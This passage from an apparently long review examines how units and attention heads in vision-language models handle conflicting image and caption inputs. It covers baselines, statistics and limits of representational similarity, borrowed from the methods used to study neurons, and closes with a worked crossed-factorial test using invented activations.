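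Because a model may not use the information a probe finds, Hua and colleagues also checked which label was more prominent in the internal states. They clustered the states for conflicting pairs without using labels, then measured how well the clusters matched the image labels and the caption labels on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen2.5-VL on Pascal VOC, the clusters matched the labels for whichever channel the question was about. On CIFAR-100, they matched the caption labels better even when the question was about the image.

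Across all models, collections and questions, the gap between the two scores in the final layer correlated with accuracy at 0.94. This is not very surprising, because the final layer's state determines the next word, so states that lead to the answer "dog" are likely to resemble each other. The clusters may reflect the answer the model is about to give, as with the output-word confound in studies of single neurons. The same pattern in earlier layers would be better evidence that the model selects a source before choosing a word.

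### Heads that follow the question and heads that don't

Hua and colleagues then looked for attention heads in Qwen2.5-VL that influence which source the model reports. They multiplied each head's output at the last token by a factor α, using 21 values from −10 to 10. A value of 1 leaves the head unchanged, 0 removes its output, and negative values reverse it. They tested every head on 100 conflicting pairs from Pascal VOC, asking about the image and the caption in turn.

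They describe two types of head. Increasing α for a "router head" makes the model more likely to report whichever channel the question is about. A "promotion head" always favors the same channel, image or caption, whatever the question. To exclude heads whose scaling simply damaged the model's language, they required any loss of answers from one channel to come with a gain in answers from the other.

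The table gives accuracy, in percent, with one head of each type multiplied by 10:

| Head multiplied by 10 | Pascal VOC, image | Pascal VOC, caption | ImageNet100, image | ImageNet100, caption | CUB-Color, image | CUB-Color, caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 | 88.3 | 86.6 | 59.4 | 78.1 |
| Router | 95.2 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 88.3 | 60.8 | 73.2 |
| Image promotion | 96.3 | 55.0 | 92.7 | 68.0 | 63.1 | 43.5 |
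| Caption promotion | 73.5 | 96.3 | 70.2 | 95.2 | 40.3 | 95.6 |

The evidence for the promotion heads is strong. Hua and colleagues chose these heads on Pascal VOC, and the heads also had the expected effect in both directions on all four other collections. If the researchers had asked only about images, the image promotion head and the router head would have looked alike, because both raised accuracy on those questions.

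The evidence for the router head is less certain. On CUB-Color, the head slightly helped with images and hurt with captions, as a weak image promotion head would. On the two CIFAR collections, it raised image accuracy by 9 or 10 points and slightly lowered caption accuracy, which was already about 98%. Among the collections not used to choose the head, only ImageNet100 showed clear improvements in both accuracies, and those gains were small.

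Scaling the head by a factor of 10 also takes it far outside its normal range, so the size of these effects doesn't show how much the head contributes to an ordinary answer. Scaling doesn't show what activates the head either. An image promotion head might bring information about the dog to the last token, or it might suppress information about the caption. Inserting the head's output for a different picture, as in the test with the church and the bridge, would help distinguish these explanations.

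### When the picture conflicts with stored knowledge

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, made this kind of replacement but changed the question and kept the picture the same. They used images of familiar objects in the wrong color, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either "What color is this strawberry here?" or "What color is a strawberry usually?" The prompt does not include the fact that strawberries are red, so the image conflicts with what the model learned in training, not with a second input.

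They tested five models from the Qwen-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma families. When the strawberry had its normal color, the models answered the "usually" question correctly 92% to 96% of the time. When it was blue, accuracy fell to between 18% and 56%. The rest of the analysis used only the images for which a model answered both questions correctly, which were 73 to 212 of the 467, depending on the model.

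For each image, Lietzow and colleagues copied a head's output at the last token from the run with one question into the run with the other. They then selected the 2.5% to 4.8% of heads with the strongest effects. Most of these were "promoting" heads, whose copied output moved the answer toward that of the run it came from. Setting all promoting heads to zero changed 68% to 96% of the "usually" answers, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture. They conclude that the models answer from the image by default and need these heads to answer from stored knowledge.

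The heads therefore seem necessary for the stored-knowledge answer. Lietzow and colleagues also call them sufficient, but their figures for single heads don't support this. Copying a head's output from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed the answer in 26.9% to 74.0% of cases. Copying in the other direction, which tests whether a head can produce the stored-knowledge answer, changed the answer in at most 2.6% of cases.

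The size of the difference also depends on how they chose the heads. In a second analysis, they kept the question the same and changed the picture between the normal and altered colors. This table compares the effects of ablating the heads from each analysis:

| Model | Heads chosen by changing the question: "usually" / "here" answers changed | Heads chosen by changing the picture: "usually" / "here" answers changed |
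|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 84.9% / 1.4% | 1.4% / 40.6% |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 68.4% / 2.4% | 0.5% / 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% / 7.5% | 3.8% / 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% / 0.8% | 35.7% / 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% / 1.7% | 25.7% / 1.8% |

In three of the five models, heads chosen by changing the picture mattered more for the answer about the picture. Lietzow and colleagues point out that even the largest of these effects, 40.6%, is smaller than any effect on stored-knowledge answers in the main analysis, which supports their view that answers from the picture are more robust. But the stored-knowledge answers may also have been easier to change because the models were already closer to getting them wrong.

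The promoting heads seem to have at least two functions. A few "writing" heads in the late layers directly raise or lower the logit of a color word. In these heads, the difference between the two runs ranked the picture's color among the top 20 words in more than 80% of examples. Most of the other heads almost never did this, although removing them could still change the answer. Lietzow and colleagues call these "routing" heads because they affect which information reaches the later layers.

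Routing works differently across models. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected heads' share of attention on image tokens was about 0.19 to 0.24 higher for the "here" question than for the "usually" question. In PaliGemma, that share was high for both questions and barely changed, but the information the heads took from the tokens did change. A researcher who looked only at attention would therefore miss PaliGemma's routing heads.

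Ablating one head at a time can also miss the effect. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating all 21 promoting heads together changed some answers, but 85.5% of those answers didn't change when any single head was ablated. In PaliGemma 3B, however, ablating a single head changed 58.7% of the stored-knowledge answers. If ablating one neuron at a time can also miss effects, a neuron may have a role even when ablating it changes no answers.

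The heads aren't specific to color, because the same analysis found most of the original promoting heads in a second set of images with other oddities, such as a snowplow clearing sand. Ablating the heads found with these images changed 38% to 59% of the stored-knowledge answers and 4% to 14% of the answers about the picture. The samples were small, with 17 to 33 images per model, and the difference between the two kinds of answers wasn't significant for LLaVA-NeXT.

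Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that the heads may partly respond to the question's wording rather than to the conflict. They suggest pairing each of the two questions with both the normal and altered pictures and measuring the interaction for each head. A head that helps resolve the conflict should have a larger effect for a blue strawberry with the "usually" question than the separate effects of picture and question would predict.

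### Making one source less reliable

A model may follow the text because it gives text more weight, or because the text provides clearer evidence. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave four models 2,765 questions, each with an image that supported one answer and a typed passage that supported another. For example, the image might show a blue sky while the passage described it as gray.

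They blurred the image at six levels and replaced between none and all of the words in the passage with random ones, also in six steps, giving 36 combinations for each question. Blurring the image or corrupting the passage moved the models toward the other input's answer.

To explain these changes, they measured each model's preference as the log-odds of the text's answer against the image's answer. A positive value favors the text, a negative value favors the image, and zero means no preference. They took this measurement with the question alone (π), with the passage added (s_T), and with the image added instead (s_V). The evidence from each source is the change it causes:

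e_T = s_T − π and e_V = s_V − π

Their prediction for both sources together is

s = π + β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V

where β_T and β_V are the weights of text and image. If both weights are 1, this becomes s_T + s_V − π, which has the same form as the additive prediction for a neuron with a light, a sound and a baseline.

Qwen3.5-4B, answering questions about ordinary photographs, shows why the distinction between evidence and weight matters. With clean inputs, the average evidence was 6.13 for the text and −3.01 for the image, and π was −0.15. The fitted weights were 0.426 for text and 0.756 for images. The prediction for average evidence is therefore

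−0.15 + 0.426 × 6.13 − 0.756 × 3.01 ≈ 0.18

The model's answers slightly favor the text, even though it gives the image almost twice as much weight. A researcher who looked only at the answers would probably conclude that the model relies more on text.

Barua and colleagues fitted the equation's weights on inputs with at most one corrupted source, then tested them on new questions with both sources corrupted. The equation explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models and 69% in Gemma 3. A rule that followed only the source with the stronger preference did much worse. The weights worked almost as well when the researchers blacked out pixels instead of blurring the image and made the passage less relevant instead of scrambling it.

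Adding an interaction between the two kinds of evidence raised the explained variation by at most 0.1 percentage points. But the two sources were designed to disagree on every question, so the experiment barely tests agreement, and a unit that responds only to matching inputs would have little chance to affect the answers. Units can also interact strongly inside a network while their combined effect on the log-odds is close to additive, so the result describes how the model as a whole weighs evidence rather than how any single unit does.

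In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) compared models with an ideal observer, which weights each source by its reliability. Six vision-language models changed their weights in the right direction, but by only 11% to 82% as much as the ideal observer. They sometimes ignored a coarse image instead of giving it less weight, and many of their answers copied the text.

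Xie and Alanwar also tested models that control simulated robots. In some scenes, the robot could do any of several tasks, and only the typed instruction identified the right one. In others, the layout alone identified the task. When the researchers replaced the instruction with one for a different task, one model trained on both kinds of scene completed the new task 98% of the time in the first kind and never in the second. Another model, in scenes where the layout identified the task, followed the new instruction in 28% of trials, did the task suggested by the layout in 30%, and did neither in 42%.

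The same network can therefore follow text in one setting and ignore it in another. A unit tested only in scenes where the text is redundant might look purely visual even though text affects it in other scenes.

### Help, interference and neutral inputs

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, tested 47 models and found an average accuracy of 0.852 on congruent trials and 0.567 on incongruent ones. The misleading words were in the pictures and the prompt contained only the question, so the difference doesn't measure conflict between the two input channels. The averages also include Flanker tasks, in which the model has to identify a central symbol, such as an arrow, surrounded by other symbols.

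The difference of 0.285 could come from matching information that helps, conflicting information that interferes, or both. Wang and colleagues' main comparison can't separate these effects because it has no neutral condition. If accuracy with neutral information were 0.80, matching information would add about 0.05 and conflicting information would subtract about 0.23. If it were 0.60, matching information would account for nearly all of the difference.

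The same problem applies to a unit's activation, as it would to the Winfrey neuron's if her picture were shown with Hussein's name. Hua and colleagues' trials with the image alone would provide only a partial comparison, because their prompts are also shorter. A caption of the same length that names no animal would be a better baseline.

Barua and colleagues' most heavily altered inputs come close to being neutral. A passage of random words or an entirely black picture still fills the channel but carries little or no useful information. The relevant but uninformative passages they wrote are better because they are also fluent. These inputs could show how much a conflicting source interferes, but not how much a matching one helps, since the experiment had no matching pairs. Hua and colleagues had matching pairs but no neutral ones.

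Hua and colleagues and Lietzow and colleagues both changed heads only at the last token, which the latter note may underestimate components that act earlier, for example while the model processes the image tokens. A unit that responds to only one channel may be easiest to find during this earlier processing, before attention has mixed the two.

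## Where the comparison with recorded neurons fails

Much of the physiologists' method works unchanged on a network. A researcher who finds a unit that responds to violins in one set of photographs should test it on another set, as Quian Quiroga and colleagues did with concept cells. Pairing every picture with every caption separates their effects, as pairing films with sounds did in mice. It is just as necessary to check whether a third factor causes the response, although in a model that factor is more likely to be the next output word than a body movement.

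Other parts of the method rely on properties of neurons that units don't have, so the test has to change.

### Senses and input channels

A physiologist who plays a sound knows that it reaches the brain through the ear. In a model, the name "Halle Berry" can arrive as pixels or as text tokens, and researchers call both "text". The network in *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons* (Kim, Hannan and Kenyon, 2017) had one input for a photograph of a face and another for a small grayscale image of the printed name. Both inputs fed into a joint layer, where units learned to respond to both. The name was made of pixels, as in the CLIP experiments, but it had its own route into the network, as typed text does in LLaVA.

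Layers with separate inputs can still affect each other. In a smaller network, Kim and colleagues used handwritten characters as one input and printed characters as the other. An ambiguous handwritten character alone produced activations in the handwriting layer that were slightly closer to those for a typical "B" (distance 0.6123) than to those for a typical "13" (0.6131). When they added a printed "13", the activations became closer to "13" (0.4020) than to "B" (0.4271), because the joint layer sends feedback to the handwriting layer. Researchers therefore need to state which input receives each stimulus and check how the layers are connected, because a layer's name doesn't show which inputs can affect it.

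### One response or hundreds of values

Physiologists measure a neuron's response by counting its spikes in a chosen period after the stimulus. A unit in a language model has a value at every token position, and the rule for combining these values can determine the test's result.

Suppose a unit has an activation of 8 at four of the 256 tokens in a violin picture and at the word "violin" in a ten-token caption, and zero at every other token. Its maximum activation is 8 for both, but its average is 0.125 for the picture and 0.8 for the caption.

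Taking the maximum activation across tokens biases the comparison toward the channel with more tokens. If activations unrelated to the stimulus were independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the largest of 256 picture-token activations would average about 2.8, and the largest of ten from the other channel about 1.5. The picture would then seem to activate the unit more even if it had no effect.

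The order of the inputs also matters in models where each token draws only on earlier ones, because activity at the image tokens can't depend on a caption that comes later. A crossed test at those tokens would find no effect of the caption, even if the caption affects the unit at later tokens. It is better to measure the unit at the same token in every condition, after both inputs, and to repeat the test with the order reversed. The last token of a fixed question would work, but the question shouldn't ask for the instrument's name, because the model is computing its answer at that token.

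### Repeating the stimulus

A neuron's response varies from trial to trial, so researchers present each picture several times. A network with fixed weights and settings gives the same activation each time, apart from tiny rounding differences, so running it repeatedly on one photograph is no more informative than running it once.

The statistical test should use the variation between stimuli. Pairing 20 violin photographs with ten captions each gives 200 pairs but still only 20 photographs. If the average activation for each photograph has a standard deviation of 2, the standard error is 2/√20, or 0.45. Treating the 200 pairs as independent would give 0.14 and make the result look much more certain than it is. Sentences from the same passage also resemble each other, so *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) held out whole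 passages for testing when matching language-model units with brain recordings.

Ghosh and Butler note that networks with different random starting weights may learn different solutions, and recommend reporting how often a result occurs and under what conditions. A violin unit found in one copy of a model, like a neuron recorded in one patient, may be real but not typical.

### Choosing a baseline

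Silence is a natural baseline for hearing, though it isn't perfectly neutral. Ghosh and Butler point out that an animal in a "unisensory" task still detects signals from its other senses, or their unnatural absence.

For a vision-language model, a researcher could leave out the image, send a blank gray one or send random noise, but these are three different inputs. Leaving out the image also removes its tokens. A blank gray image keeps them but may resemble a wall, and noise is full of fine detail unlike that in ordinary photographs.

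The choice can change how researchers classify a unit. In this invented example, the unit's activation is 9 for a violin picture with the caption "violin" and 6 for the same picture with a neutral caption:

| In place of the violin picture | With "violin" | With neutral caption | Additivity contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | 2 | 1 | 9 − 6 − 2 + 1 = +2 |
| Gray image | 5 | 2 | 9 − 6 − 5 + 2 = 0 |
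| Noise | 6 | 2 | 9 − 6 − 6 + 2 = −1 |

The unit is superadditive, additive or subadditive depending on the baseline. The word adds 3 when the model receives the violin picture, compared with 1, 3 or 4, respectively, in the baseline condition.

A crossed test with violins and drums avoids the problem because every condition contains an ordinary picture and an ordinary caption. But it can't show whether the drum picture suppresses the unit or fails to activate it. The best baseline for distinguishing these is probably the unit's average activation over many photographs of unrelated things, each with the same number of tokens as the violin picture. With only one such photograph, the result could depend on what it showed.

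### Activations below zero

A neuron can't fire fewer than zero spikes, and some network units can't output less than zero either. Rectified linear units (ReLUs), for example, output zero for any negative input. *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* uses this property to classify a unit as selective for one task if it responds to stimuli in that task and outputs zero for all stimuli in the other task.

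This definition doesn't work for units whose activations can be negative, and the enhancement index can also be misleading for them. If the better single input gives an activation of −0.5 and the pair gives 1, the index is 100 × (1 + 0.5) / (−0.5) = −300%, although the activation has risen. Even with positive activations, the percentage depends on where zero is. A rise from 4 to 9 is 125%, but adding 10 to every activation makes it a rise from 14 to 19, which is 36%.

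The additivity contrast, with its baseline term, doesn't have this problem, because the extra 10 is added twice and subtracted twice.

The scale of a unit's activations is also arbitrary. Doubling a ReLU's input weights and bias doubles its activation, and halving its output weights then leaves the network's output unchanged. An activation of 8 in one unit is therefore not necessarily a stronger response than an activation of 2 in another. Rescaling a unit can change whether its activation passes a fixed threshold, but it doesn't affect percentages. To compare units, researchers can divide each difference in activation by the unit's standard deviation across unrelated stimuli.

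Even the additivity contrast depends on whether researchers measure a unit's input or its output. Suppose that a ReLU's weighted input is −2 at baseline, and that the picture and the word each add 3. The inputs for baseline, picture, word and both together are −2, 1, 1 and 4, which are exactly additive (4 − 1 − 1 − 2 = 0). The outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 4, which give a contrast of +2. This interaction arises entirely because the ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. Researchers can't detect this in a neuron from spike counts alone, but in a network they can measure both input and output, and they should report which one they used.

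### Testing every unit

Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded about a thousand neurons, but a researcher can test all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in LLaVA 1.5 with the same stimuli. Even if none of them distinguished violins from drums, a test with pictures at a threshold of p < 0.05 would select about 17,600 by chance.

Requiring the same preference in a test with text would remove some false positives, but too many would remain. If the two tests were independent, 0.25% of the neurons would pass both by chance, and half of those, about 440, would prefer the same instrument both times and falsely appear cross-modal. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of neurons, which lowers it to 0.00000014 for each test. Another option is to select a few candidates with one set of stimuli and test only those with a second set. The second set is necessary with either method, because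 the largest of 352,256 measured effects is almost certainly an overestimate.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a neuroscience demonstration of this problem. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to emotion because they hadn't corrected for the number of tests. The paper repeats the mistake with a BERT model with random weights. Across 300 IMDb sentences, some components of the model's activations still correlated with whether the sentence was positive or negative (p < 0.05).

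Correcting for the number of tests should remove those correlations, but not effects that are well above chance yet no larger than in a random network. For these, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same analysis on a network with the same design and random weights. Even in such a network, many units would probably distinguish photographs of violins from photographs of drums, because the colors and outlines differ. To interpret the number of such units in a trained model, researchers need to know how many the random network has.

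### Experiments that only a network allows

Patients go home after days or weeks, so a researcher who later thinks of a missing control usually can't test it on the same neuron. With a saved model, the researcher can return to the same unit and repeat any stimulus exactly. Ghosh and Butler describe artificial networks as "fully observable" and "fully malleable", since researchers can read and change any unit.

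Ablating units in a trained network can test the idea that opposite neurons help detect conflict between the senses. According to Ghosh and Butler, Rideaux and colleagues did this in 2021 and showed that congruent and opposite units both have a role in deciding whether two signals share a cause. The result supports the idea, although monkeys may not use their opposite neurons in the same way.

Researchers can also ablate several units together, which would be very difficult with scattered neurons in an animal. As with Qwen-VL's attention heads, ablating units one at a time can miss an effect because another pathway may compensate.

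### Multimodal networks and the hippocampus

Brains and multimodal networks could still represent things in similar ways despite these differences. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues, 2022) started from the resemblance between CLIP's units and concept cells. It used existing functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans of five people who had viewed each of 50 pictures 35 times. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels, each containing a great many neurons.

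The researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA). For each pair of pictures, they measured how much the patterns of voxel activity differed, then did the same with a network's activations. The RSA score is the correlation between the two sets of differences.

Across the whole hippocampus, participants' sets of differences didn't agree with each other (average correlation −0.012), so Choksi and colleagues used only the 30 most responsive voxels. CLIP didn't match these voxels significantly better than a comparable network trained only on pictures. But when they grouped the networks, those trained on both pictures and language did significantly better than those trained on either alone. The multimodal group also reached the noise ceiling, the level of agreement between participants.

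This comparison is weak evidence for anything like concept cells. The participants and the multimodal networks were shown only pictures, so it shows how training with language affects a network's representation of pictures, not whether the hippocampus or the network responds to the same concept in pictures and in text. The networks in each group also weren't independent. For example, the visual group included three versions of one network trained to resist small changes to its input. Choksi and colleagues acknowledge that fMRI can't identify individual concept cells.

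### Vision and language at brain electrodes

*Revealing Vision-Language Integration in the Brain with Multimodal Networks* (2024) uses electrodes inside the brain, which record the combined electrical activity of many nearby neurons. Seven patients aged 4 to 19 watched films while 1,090 electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers tried to predict this activity from networks' activations for the films' frames and dialogue, separately for the starts of words and for scene cuts.

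An electrode passed the weak test if a model with both vision and language predicted its activity better than every single-modality network at either words or scene cuts. The strict test required this at both. To control for differences in design and training data, the researchers also compared two versions of the SLIP network, one trained on images alone and the other trained on captions as well.

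| Comparison | Passed at words | Passed at scene cuts | Passed at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and language against one modality | 213 | 60 | 12 |
| SLIP with captions against SLIP without | 218 | 73 | 28 |

The paper's headline figure of 141 sites, or 13%, is the average of the four counts for words and scene cuts. The strict counts are only 1.1% and 2.6% of the electrodes.

The first comparison has another weakness. The models with both modalities included two that simply joined the features of separate vision and language networks. An electrode could therefore pass by picking up separate neurons for sight and speech, as an EEG electrode can. A further test required a network that integrates the two to do better than these simple combinations. All 12 electrodes from the strict test passed. (The results table gives 28, but this must be a mistake, because the researchers applied the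 test only to those 12.)

This last test resembles a comparison with the additive prediction for a neuron, but a network might also do better because its features are generally more useful. The SLIP comparison has better controls, but both versions processed only the film frame. It shows that learning from captions produces image features that better predict activity at some electrodes. Neurons near those electrodes might respond to the meaning of a picture without receiving any information about speech.

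The frames and dialogue also came from the same moments in the films. Playing the dialogue of one scene over the frames of another would help separate their effects. According to the paper, what these sites do "is unclear".

### Similar populations with different units

Even a perfect RSA score wouldn't show that a brain and a network have matching units. RSA compares only the differences between stimuli, and very different units can produce the same differences. Here are two imaginary networks with two units each:

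| Picture and caption | Network 1, unit A | Network 1, unit B | Network 2, unit C | Network 2, unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin, "violin" | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Violin, "drum" | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Drum, "violin" | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Drum, "drum" | −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

Unit A responds only to the picture and unit B only to the caption, so both are modality-selective. Unit C adds the two inputs, like a congruent neuron. Unit D responds most to a drum in the picture and to a violin in the caption, like an opposite neuron.

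If we treat each row as a point whose coordinates are the two activations, the distances between points are the same in both networks. They are 2 when only the picture or only the caption changes and 2.83 when both change. RSA based on these distances would give a perfect score, even though the first network has no cross-modal units and the second has no modality-selective ones.

The second network is the first rotated by 45 degrees, with C = (A + B)/√2 and D = (B − A)/√2. The rotation changes what each unit responds to but keeps every distance between response patterns the same. Khosla and Williams (2023) point out in *Soft Matching Distance* that several popular similarity measures don't change under such rotations. Choksi and colleagues measured differences by correlation, which some rotations affect, but this measure doesn't match individual units either.

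RSA scores can also be high because of the particular stimuli. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) simulated two systems that process their inputs in very different ways. The same two systems had a high score for one set of birds and bicycles but a low score for a set of dogs and airplanes, because the birds and bicycles happened to have input features that made the systems look alike.

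A score may also reflect only part of what a network does. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to compute one easy property of its input and one hard one. It learned both, but the easy property accounted for more than 50% of the variation in its activations and the hard one for only about 5%. By RSA, the network was very similar to one that computed only the easy property.

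Lampinen and colleagues also warn that a model can reach the noise ceiling and still miss important features, because two brains may represent the same feature in incompatible ways. This is another reason to be cautious about the hippocampus result.

### Evidence that some units correspond

However, individual units do seem to matter. Khosla and Williams matched units between pairs of image networks and found that randomly rotating one network's activations made the matches worse, even when the networks had different designs or training data. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report similar agreement between brain systems and networks trained on the same modality.

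The effect is small in language models. De Varda and colleagues compared one model with 12 others by matching each unit in one with the most correlated unit in the other. The average correlation on new sentences was 0.27, and it fell to 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop occurred in every pair, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but most of the correlation doesn't depend on the original units. Matches with voxels in people reading sentences fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. Some other rotations gave better matches than the original units, so the correspondence is only partial.

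*Contravariance Theory* (2026) presents a proof that if two sufficiently minimal networks solve a sufficiently hard task and are similar at the population level, their single units must also match. Large vision-language models may not be minimal enough for this result to apply. Lu and colleagues ablated more than a thousand random neurons in InstructBLIP with negligible effect, which suggests that the model has many more neurons than it needs to describe a picture.

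A neuron and a model unit can also respond similarly to pictures alone or sentences alone and still combine pictures and text differently. A direct test would present the same crossed pictures and names to a patient and a model, then check whether each neuron and its matching unit have similar main effects and a similar interaction.

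## A complete test of one unit, worked through with numbers

The example below tests a unit in a single-stream model by combining the crossed pairs, baselines and controls from earlier experiments. All the activations are invented.

The model receives a photograph of a violin or a trumpet, followed by a typed caption that names one of the two instruments. Every prompt ends with the same unrelated question, "Is seven an odd number?" The researcher records the unit's activation at the question mark, after the model has processed both inputs. The answer is always "yes", so a difference in activation between conditions can't come from the word the model is about to produce.

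### Four conditions and three effects

Each condition has a two-letter name, with the image first. VT, for example, is a violin picture with a trumpet caption. If the same letters also stand for the unit's average activation in each condition, then

image effect = ½[(VV + VT) − (TV + TT)]

text effect = ½[(VV + TV) − (VT + TT)]

interaction = VV − VT − TV + TT

The image effect and the text effect are the unit's two main effects. The interaction, (VV − VT) − (TV − TT), is how much larger the caption's effect is with a violin picture than with a trumpet picture.

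A researcher with only matching pairs knows VV and TT but not VT or TV. Adding the two main effects shows why this isn't enough:

image effect + text effect

= ½[(VV + VT − TV − TT) + (VV + TV − VT − TT)]

= ½[2VV − 2TT]

= VV − TT

The image effect and the text effect add up to VV − TT, because VT and TV cancel whatever their values. If VV − TT is 7, the image effect could be 7 and the text effect 0, or the reverse. Each could also be 3.5, or the image effect could be 10 and the text effect −3.

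Subtracting the text effect from the image effect leaves VT − TV, so the mismatched pairs provide the information needed to tell the two effects apart. Calculating the interaction requires all four conditions.

Here are five units that a test with matching pairs can't tell apart, because VV is 8 and TT is 1 for all of them:

| Unit | VV | VT | TV | TT | Image effect | Text effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
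| Image-only | 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Text-only | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Additive | 8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Agreement-only | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | +7 |
| Either-input | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 | −7 |

The main effects identify the image-only and text-only units, but they are the same for the other three. Only the interaction distinguishes the unit that adds its inputs, the unit that needs a violin in both channels, and the unit that needs a violin in either channel.

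The sign of the interaction therefore matters, but some measures discard it. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes an index for neurons recorded during a navigation task. The index is the absolute value of the interaction divided by the sum of the four responses. The agreement-only unit would score 7/11, or 0.64, and the either-input unit 7/25, or 0.28. The scores differ although the interactions are the same size, and neither score shows the sign. Taking the absolute value also makes noise look like an interaction. When the researchers shuffled the trial labels, the index was still about 0.2.

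A sixth kind of unit responds to any match. If VV and TT are both 8 and the mismatched conditions are both 1, the two main effects are zero and the interaction is 14. Neurons with this pattern may exist in the brain. *Distributed functions of prefrontal and parietal cortices during sequential categorical decisions* has a separate class, called pure match/non-match neurons, for those with a significant interaction between two successive stimuli but no significant effect of either one alone.

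### Neutral pictures and captions

The four conditions can't show whether a violin raises the activation or a trumpet lowers it, so the design also needs neutral inputs.

Adding neutral pictures and neutral captions (N) gives nine conditions. The neutral pictures have as many tokens as the others, and the neutral captions are ordinary sentences about unrelated things. These conditions can also change the interpretation of an interaction, as with these two units:

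| Picture | Unit A, "violin" | Unit A, "trumpet" | Unit A, neutral | Unit B, "violin" | Unit B, "trumpet" | Unit B, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violin | 8 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Trumpet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neutral | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have the agreement-only pattern in the original four conditions, but only Unit A needs a violin in both channels. For Unit B, a violin in either channel is enough unless the other channel contains a trumpet. Replacing the trumpet with neutral inputs distinguishes the units, because the interaction, VV − VN − NV + NN, is then +7 for Unit A and −7 for Unit B.

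With more than two concepts per channel, the interaction is no longer a single number. *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (Hessel and Lee, 2020) uses a general method for separating the additive part of a model's output from the rest. The additive prediction for a pair is the average for its picture plus the average for its text, minus the overall average. The pair's interaction is its actual output minus this prediction. *MultiViz* (2022) includes the same calculation in a set of tools for studying multimodal models.

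For Unit A, the additive prediction for VV is 3.33 + 3.33 − 1.78 = 4.89, which leaves an interaction of 3.11. For Unit B, the prediction is 5.67 + 5.67 − 3.33 = 8, which leaves an interaction of 0, but six of the other eight conditions have an interaction of +2.33 or −2.33. A researcher who calculated only the interaction for VV would wrongly conclude that Unit B is additive. It is safer to report all nine averages and calculate the interaction for each set of four conditions needed to answer a particular question.

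Hessel and Lee's method also requires pairing every picture with every text, even when they don't match. They used it to remove interactions between picture and text from models' outputs and measure how much accuracy dropped. The accuracy of LXMERT, a model that answers questions about pictures, fell from 70.3% to 40.5% on a set of questions designed to require both inputs. But on many of the seven tasks based on social media posts, removing the interactions changed accuracy little or not at all, even for models that could learn them. That a network can combine pictures and text is therefore weak evidence that it does so in a given task.

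### Ruling out other explanations

If the test used only one photograph of each instrument, the unit might be responding to brown wood, a concert stage or the player's face. Using 20 photographs of each, with varied backgrounds and players, makes these explanations much less likely. Someone should also check every picture for writing, such as a maker's name on a trumpet or a title on sheet music. Lemesle and colleagues found that a word in a picture often changes CLIP's answer, so a poster with the word "violin" could produce an image effect even if the unit doesn't respond to the instrument itself.

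Captions need the same variety. If all of them contain "violin" or "trumpet", the unit may respond to the spelling. Some should use a very differently spelled name, such as "fiddle" for the violin, or describe the instrument without naming it. The captions must also have the same number of tokens. Otherwise the closing question would start at a different position for each instrument, and a position-sensitive unit would seem to have a text effect.

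Even a perfect set of violins and trumpets can't show that the unit is specific to violins. It might respond to string instruments in general, or to anything made of wood. Pictures and captions of cellos, guitars and wooden chairs would help distinguish these possibilities.

The researcher should also repeat the test with the caption before the picture. A unit that follows whichever input came last will look text-only when the picture comes first and image-only when the caption comes first. If the researcher averages the two orders, VT and TV both become 4.5, and the unit looks exactly like the additive one, so the researcher has to keep the results for each order separate.

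The same is true of the closing question. Asking about the number seven controls for the answer, but the model may not bring any information about the instruments to that position, because the question doesn't require it. A lack of response there is therefore weak evidence that the unit ignores both inputs. Two more versions of the test ask which instrument the picture shows and which one the caption names, as Hua and colleagues did with other objects. If the unit looks image-only on the picture question and text-only on the caption question, its response depends on either the requested source or the answer. Averaging over these questions would again make the unit look additive.

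Having the model answer with a letter, as Zhao and colleagues did for emotions, would separate the instrument from the word the model produces. If the model answers with the instrument's name instead, the names should start with different tokens. Hua and colleagues excluded examples where the answers for the picture and the caption started with the same token, which could happen with "violin" and "viola".

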